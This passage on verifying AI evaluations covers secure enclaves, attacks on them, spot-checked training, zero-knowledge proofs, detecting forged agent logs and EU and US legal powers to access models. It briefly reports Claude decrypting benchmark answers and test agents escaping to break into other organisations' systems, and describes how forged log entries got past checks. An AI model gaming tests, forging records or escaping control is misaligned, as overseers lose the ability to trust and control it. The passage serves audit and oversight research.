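The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without the enclave, which more than doubles the processor's cost.

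Compression also makes the result harder to interpret. The enclave's model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the GPU version scored 58.9%, although they also differed in how much text they could take in. The design allows a developer to deploy the full model based on a test of the compressed one. An assessor shouldn't accept that without evidence that the two behave alike, because the attestation proves only that the compressed model was made from the full one.

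Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that GPUs with built-in enclaves lose less than 5% of their speed. They describe a 2024 trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The trial was tiny and involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

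The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing the test code and agreeing on it, even with everyone on the same call. This step is hard to skip because an enclave protects secrets only from people outside it. If the developer approved test code that printed the model's weights, the enclave would run it and print them.

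A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a proprietary Google model in an enclave on Google's cloud. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The non-profit AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Hiding the prompts makes it much harder for a developer to train on the test questions. NIST has also begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep data private.

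But secrecy can conflict with good testing. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, only one combined score leaves the enclave. A score alone would not have revealed, for example, that Claude had decrypted the answers to BrowseComp. An assessor using an enclave should negotiate in advance to see at least a sample of the model's responses.

### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list three classes of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Active attacks interfere with the enclave while it runs. Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which can give an outsider access to the enclave. When someone discovers a weakness, verifiers can stop accepting attestations from the affected software, but this doesn't restore confidence in the evidence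 they have already relied on.

Physical access is a particular problem for AI governance because the developer being assessed often owns the machines or can get into the building. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protections cover, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Cloud customers worried about hackers may accept this, but an assessor may be worried about the developer. In the Gemini trial, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. The attestation was therefore weakest against Google, which also had the most to gain from cheating, though that is no reason to suspect it of doing so.

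Running the same test on chips from several vendors would help, since an attacker would have to break all of them to fake a consistent result. But breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

Enclaves are also limited in size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, judges that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

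### Checking a sample of the computation

An enclave too small for a whole model can still check parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A customer gives a provider data and settings, and later wants to know whether the provider used them.

The provider trains the model on ordinary chips and divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them from the saved numbers. The provider must not know which blocks the customer will pick until it has sent all the hashes, or it could cheat in the blocks that won't be checked.

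If the provider has tampered with *k* blocks and the customer checks a share *π* of them all, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *π*)*ᵏ*, approximately.

If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks ten has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. But if all the tampering fits into one block, the chance of finding it is only *π*, the fraction of blocks checked, so a customer who checks a tenth of the blocks will miss it nine times in ten. Jin and colleagues' calculated figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the type of cheating matters.

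| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Substitutes another model in a single step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters in a single step | 50% | 50.0% |

The method is therefore good at catching a provider that does less work to save money, but much weaker against one that makes a small, deliberate change. Smaller blocks improve the odds of detection but add overhead. Recording the evidence slowed training by 18–36% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11–28% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model also needed 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so a long training run would need a large amount of storage. *ReplayAudit* (November 2026) also combines sealed records with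 selective replay.

Recomputing a block rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because different chips round differently. The checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a provider could try to hide changes among them. When Jin and colleagues checked models' answers rather than their training, bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, gave errors large enough to conceal changes that altered the output. With the more precise float32, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, too small to conceal such changes. An assessor should settle the number format and the tolerance before the check begins.

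### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with particular secret weights gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. It then runs the model and turns the computation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. It uses these equations to produce a short proof, which anyone can check against the commitment, the input and the answer.

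The check is quick because the verifier doesn't repeat the computation. Suppose someone claims that (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) equals *x*² + 4*x* + 2. The verifier can pick a random value for *x* and compare the two sides. Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of *x*, so if the verifier chooses from a million values, a false claim has at most a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of passing. Real proofs use tests like this on much larger expressions, with further steps to keep the weights secret.

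South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from single answers to test scores. Their method produces a certificate showing that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on a dataset. An assessor could use it to confirm a developer's benchmark result without access to the weights.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce proofs. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 extra minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. According to noze, another took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take over 41 hours. Proving training is also slow. *ReplayAudit* cites 122–249 seconds for each step of LoRA fine-tuning, a method that trains only a small number of parameters.

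The technology is improving fast. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. In August the startup Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with about 31 billion parameters, on a single H100. Checking a proof took well under a second. But noze points out that Attestable did not say how long each proof took to produce or which proof system it used. The choice of proof system matters to an assessor, who needs to know that it would reject a false claim.

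This property is called soundness, and developers can fail to achieve it. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* describes how the security firm broke six systems for proving that a program ran correctly. The software that checks a proof can have a bug even when the mathematics behind the proof is correct, so an assessor should ask who has reviewed the code.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

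A provider has an incentive to switch to a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. It may also change the model for innocent reasons, such as a routine update. Either way, the old test results may no longer apply.

In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave downloads the statement from the original test before it answers any users, and compares the model hash in it with the hash of the model it has just loaded. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score. The user can keep this statement and later show it to a regulator.

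A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. The provider could still change the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or switch off a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. An assessor should record the whole configuration during the test, including filters, tools and settings, and compare it with the configuration actually running.

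An assessor needs to verify more than one answer, because a provider could use the cheaper model only some of the time. If the provider sends 5% of requests to that model, an assessor who checks 59 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of catching it at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. This works only if the provider has to commit to evidence for every answer before it learns which ones the assessor will check.

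Most commercial models don't run in enclaves, so researchers have looked for less demanding methods. Jin and colleagues' spot checks also work on individual answers. In one simpler approach, the provider returns some of the model's internal numbers so that a checker can see whether they fit the promised model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* offers a check that uses a few extra tokens, for services that already hide users' prompts from the provider. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider full proofs too computationally demanding for the provider to produce, and seek a lighter alternative in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

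An independent party can also hold a copy of the model, re-run a sample of requests and compare the answers. But the same input can give different outputs, partly because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order. A researcher at the AViD workshop presented a prototype that deals with this. According to the workshop's summary, current methods can prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. Developers have their own reason to want this, since it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. This seems the most likely use of these techniques to become routine soon.

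### Authentic records with parts missing

An authentic record may still leave out most of what happened. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was created, and a set of records has coverage if it includes everything it should. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with figures from Certisyn, a company that sells verification services. Certisyn keeps a register of web pages and records a hash of each one to show whether it has changed.

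The register covered 3,413 addresses, and Certisyn excluded 82 of them because it might not have read the whole page. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses it had received exactly that amount, and the other eight were compressed pages that it had probably cut short. The hashes were correct, but signing them, lodging them with a witness or computing them inside an enclave would not have fixed this problem, because a hash of only the beginning of a page stays the same if somebody changes the rest.

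In the same register, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between readings stayed the same length, so software that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all of the changes.

An AI developer's records can easily have the same fault. A logging tool may cut off long transcripts, and an AI agent's misbehaviour in a test may come near the end. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what its makers excluded and why. If a record lacks this information, they would let it support conclusions only about the part it contains. They keep this requirement separate from the four grades because better protection against tampering can't restore what was never in the record.

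### Comparing two records

The best way to find missing entries is to compare the company's log with one that somebody else wrote. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway's log revealed a fourth email. The comparison has to go in both directions, because an entry found only in the outside record may have been left out of the company's log, and an entry found only in the company's log may have been made up.

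Dai and colleagues tested this on AI agents. They kept an outside record of every message between the harness and the model, and of every program the agent started and file it changed. The comparison caught all 28 of the falsified runs that the hash chain had passed. In a stricter trial, they set the comparison rules before collecting any records, then altered copies of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and did not falsely report invented entries in any of 84 unaltered records.

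People and AI models that only read the logs did much worse. In an earlier set of 115 altered logs, the AI model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. An assessor shouldn't expect to spot a careful forgery by reading it closely.

The comparison also exposed faults that nobody had planted. When a model sent several commands at once, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejected the message and prompted the model to send just one, but logged neither the message nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the harness left out messages it had rejected for this or one other reason, yet each log looked complete. An omission may therefore be accidental, and an assessor should look for an innocent explanation before suspecting fraud.

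False alarms depend heavily on the rules. In another trial, the rules Dai and colleagues had set in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the last output in a run is never sent back to the model and so was missing from the part of the outside record that covers the model's inputs. After they added exceptions, the rules flagged only one. An assessor should test the rules on records known to be unaltered before accusing anyone.

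Someone determined to cheat can also exploit the rules. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the full rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Every entry with new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log passed, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A small fix then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The agents' tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on the much longer tasks that agents now do.

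The outside record is useful only if the company can't rewrite it too. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and these matched their own records exactly. An assessor of an AI operator could ask for the provider's copies in the same way. A developer that runs its own model has no outside provider, so the assessor would need another source, such as a cloud company's invoices.

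Assessors can also compare two records to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose the agent's log contains 900 actions and the gateway's contains 950, with 870 appearing in both, so that 30 are only in the agent's log and 80 are only in the gateway's. If each log misses actions independently and at random, about 30 × 80 ÷ 870, or roughly 3, are missing from both. But someone hiding an action would try to bypass both logs, so the estimate is of little use for detecting deliberate concealment and mainly reflects careless record-keeping.

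### Whether technical proof creates misplaced trust

Paris and colleagues' warning that technical verification can create misplaced trust applies to hashes, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in methods that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy without revealing the model. An attacker who engineered the training data could obtain a certificate of over 99% accuracy on the test data for a model that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof was sound and the model did get the certified score, but that score didn't show how accurate the model would be on new data, as a buyer would assume.

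In the same paper, Luck and colleagues also set out stricter requirements for these certificates, and a general protocol that they prove meets them. Their work supports the reply to critics that gaps of this kind can sometimes be fixed once someone notices them. A sensible precaution in any such test is to make the developer commit to the model before the assessor draws the test questions.

Supporters of verification also accept that it has limits. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends asking for specific proofs with a defined scope. It considers zero-knowledge proofs suitable when there is little data, an algorithm can interpret it, and its authenticity is already established. The post, which also appeared under the title *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, concedes that a company that chooses the data to be checked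 can cherry-pick it or supply decoys. It proposes tracking where the hardware is and where the secret data originates, which requires inspectors and laws as well as cryptography. The AViD workshop's summary similarly expects good assurance to combine methods that fail in different ways.

The critics are right about the danger, but assessors still have reason to use these tools, because the alternative is usually the developer's word, which has all the same gaps and no proof. Paris and colleagues themselves want to reform the field and add non-technical checks. As with a restated claim, an assessor can compare what the proof shows, such as "a model with this hash scored 84% on these 500 questions", with what the developer tells its customers.

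## Access that assessors can obtain by law

Most assessors can test evidence such as logs and hashes only if the developer agrees to hand it over, but a few public authorities can demand evidence and punish a refusal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most far-reaching power of this kind over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

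### What the Commission can demand

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents and information. Article 91 lets it request the documentation that the Act already requires developers to write, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. This could cover much of the evidence outside the model, such as test logs and the minutes of a release decision. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

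Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines.

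The Act itself mentions only access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for:

- access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and internal access
- the source code and the model's weights
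- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

The list is not exhaustive, and access can extend to every level that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so a developer could not meet the requirement with a connection too slow to run thousands of tests. Developers must also remove other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

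This is full white-box access, which outside evaluators have rarely if ever had at the leading developers. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and people already disagree about how much access is appropriate for a given purpose. The Commission would have a strong case for seeing the weights if it were looking for a hidden objective, but a weak one if it only wanted to repeat a benchmark.

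The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test prompts might train its next model on them, or work out what the Commission suspects. But an unlogged account that can read a model's weights is a security risk, and if the developer later disputes a result, it will have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's. The Commission should therefore keep a complete log itself and deposit the log's hashes with an outside witness.

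### Fines and procedure

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses model access, ignores a request for information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

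A developer's reply to the Commission deserves more weight than the developer's marketing because the Commission can punish misleading answers, but the reply is still the developer's own account.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. In urgent cases the Commission can act before opening proceedings. If it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market.

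Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for fining proceedings, including an outside assessor, agrees that the accused developer may get access to them. The Commission redacts business secrets, but it can show unredacted versions to a limited number of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not pass them on. An assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement should therefore take legal advice before volunteering anything.

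### The independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which has 60 experts serving renewable 24-month terms. Most are academics, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. A simple majority of the panel can also issue an alert about a systemic risk, which can prompt an investigation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

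When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

The Commission must take such contracts "into account", so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, because many people who can evaluate the most advanced models learned how by working with developers. Miles Brundage, for example, sits on the panel and founded AVERI, which tested a Google model inside an enclave in August 2026. If AVERI had a contract with Google for that work, the Commission would have to consider it until August 2027 when deciding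 whether to appoint Brundage to evaluate any developer's model. A strict ban might leave mostly experts with little practical experience, but a loose rule could let a developer's regular contractors evaluate that developer. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing its reasons whenever it appoints someone with a recent contract.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. The secrecy rule for EU officials in the EU's founding treaties also binds them, even after their work ends. So someone who evaluates a model for the Commission can't later use the confidential findings in a paper or a report for a private client. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

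### How far the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers could give the first systematic picture of outside access across the industry, although the Commission may keep them confidential. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

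A company that doesn't answer a request from the Commission is unlikely to be fined straight away. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The first hard case arose in the summer, when agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices.

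Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. But in early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it had not yet used its power to demand access to their models. In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations follow the requests for information. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

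The AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand every document about a model on the market and still be unable to penalise what happened in the laboratory, where many of the most worrying incidents may occur.

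Staffing is another constraint. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. An evaluation with employee-level access would take several skilled people weeks or months, so the office can probably run only a few at a time.

Even with more staff, the Commission would still face unclear criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but that developers still largely define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing. If a developer stopped testing after ten days, the Commission could not tell from the complete logs alone whether ten days was enough. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.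 This would help for the same reason that Zhao wants the policy and decision rule fixed before anyone reads the records.

### What outside evaluators get under the Code of Practice

Private assessors have none of these powers. Their closest equivalent is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code's external evaluators are separate from the experts the Commission may appoint.

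The Code's safety and security chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to the developers' own testing. There are two main exceptions. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

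Under the Code, developers who have released a model should also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. An evaluator who can test only the finished product may learn more about the refusals than about the underlying ability.

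These commitments go further than most earlier practice, but they don't give any particular evaluator a right to access. The developer chooses who gets access and makes the first judgement about what is "adequate". An evaluator it turns away can tell the AI Office, which might consider the refusal when it assesses compliance.

The AI Office is considering a more ambitious arrangement called "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. It will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be able to publish, including whether they could disclose which access the developer refused. Hungary has separately proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

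### What certification bodies get

The AI Act has different rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Some of these systems need a certificate from an independent certifier called a notified body. The notified body can read the technical documentation and see the data used to train and test the system. It can require more evidence or further tests, and if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

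Annex VII lets the notified body see the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and has made a reasoned request. The Commission, by contrast, can ask for a general-purpose model's weights without first showing that everything else has failed.

In another respect the notified body is in a stronger position than the Commission, because it doesn't need to fine anybody. A developer that refuses access doesn't get the certificate, and can't legally sell the system in the EU without it. This is the reading of the void rule under which missing evidence means no permission, so delay hurts the developer. But a developer under investigation by the Commission can usually keep selling its model while the two sides argue.

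Few developers will face this test soon. The Act lets the makers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance. Notified bodies are involved mainly in biometric systems and in products that already need outside certification. EU lawmakers have also postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Uuk notes that, from the earlier date, some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights.

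### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The EU has more experience of compulsory access to online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. Company law in many countries gives financial auditors a comparable right of access, but private AI evaluators have no such right.

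The DSA's independence rules for auditors are in some ways stricter than those for the Commission's AI experts, although the platform chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

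The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not audit something, it must explain why in the report. This rule is worth copying because it lets readers distinguish a duty the platform met from one the auditor could not check. The platform may remove confidential information before publishing the report, but regulators receive the full text.

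Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate route to the non-public data they need to study systemic risks. A national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. The platform must then provide the data or object within 15 days that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. An AI law could impose the same duty, so that a developer that refused to release its weights to an assessor would have to offer something else that could answer the assessor's question, such as a test inside an enclave.

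The weakness of this system has been its slowness. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the first large platforms had to comply with the DSA. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission will punish obstruction, but an AI assessor who had to wait two years for access would probably be examining a model that the developer had already replaced.

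### What US law lets outsiders see

US state laws on advanced AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The report has to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any.

California's emergency services agency receives somewhat more information than the public. It gets confidential reports of critical incidents and regular confidential summaries of the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries give the agency little information with which to check the assessments themselves.

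Two less prominent parts of SB 53 may be more valuable sources of evidence. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may know about records that an outsider might not think to request. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. The public cannot read that information, but an investigator with a court order might be able to. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

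New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets an outside assessor demand a log, a model or an interview.

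Federal investigators can demand records, but only for an investigation within their legal powers. In October 2026, for example, the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can generally compel documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can't punish it directly and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A company that then disobeys the court risks being held in contempt. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices and has no general mandate to decide whether a model is safe. The public usually sees the evidence only if a case follows.

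### New York City's hiring audits

A law can also require an audit without giving the auditor much power. New York City did this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the people it screens.

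The audit consists mainly of a calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

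The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other 95% did not necessarily break it. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, believe that its tool is exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. An employer's silence would have been much more informative if the law had required every large employer to state whether it used a tool and, if it thought the tool was exempt, why.

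Auditors who did get work had trouble obtaining data. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. They found practical and cultural obstacles to access, and wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Part of the difficulty is that the duty falls on the employer, while the company that sells the tool often holds the data. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to demand data from either.

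The city did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants may never learn that a tool was involved, and it received only two complaints in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law.

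The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts separately. New York's experience suggests that a duty to hire an auditor achieves little on its own. It doesn't show that compulsory audits can't work, because the city never tried one with a clear scope, a right to data and an active enforcer. The DSA provides a clear scope and a right to data, and its enforcers are starting to act.

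### Who may demand what

| Who | From whom | What they may demand | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, and experts it appoints | Developers of general-purpose models | Documents and information; model access, up to the level of employees | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed the Code | Nothing directly; signatories commit to adequate access for evaluators they accept | None that the evaluator can impose, but the developer may struggle to show that it complies with the AI Act |
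| Notified bodies (postponed to December 2027 or August 2028) | Developers of high-risk systems that need a certificate | Documents, data and further tests; trained models and parameters as a last resort | No certificate, so no legal sale in the EU |
| Auditors under the DSA | Very large platforms and search engines | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
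| Approved researchers under the DSA | Very large platforms and search engines | Data that a national regulator has approved for the research | The same |
| State of California | The largest AI developers | Published frameworks and reports; incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| State of New York (from January 2027) | The largest AI developers | Published safety protocols; incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
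| FTC | Companies relevant to an investigation | Documents, written answers and testimony | A court order, then possible contempt of court |
| Bias auditors under Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring tools | Nothing beyond what their contract allows | None for refusing the auditor; up to $1,500 per violation for using a tool without an audit |

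## Access that developers grant by agreement

Like New York's bias auditors, most outside assessors of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) see only what a contract allows. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe access decisions as ad hoc and say that organisations use different terms for the same levels of access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, produced the paper with Google's support. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of whom work for leading developers.

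### The model, information about it, and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time to test it. An assessor can have plenty of one and little of another, so the term "white-box access" does not fully describe an engagement.

Deeper access to the model lets an assessor learn more from each query. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An assessor who sees only the answers and asks 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, the assessor can read the 2% from a single query. The probability of a longer dangerous answer is harder to measure because the model could word it in many ways, but log-probabilities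 still reduce the number of samples needed.

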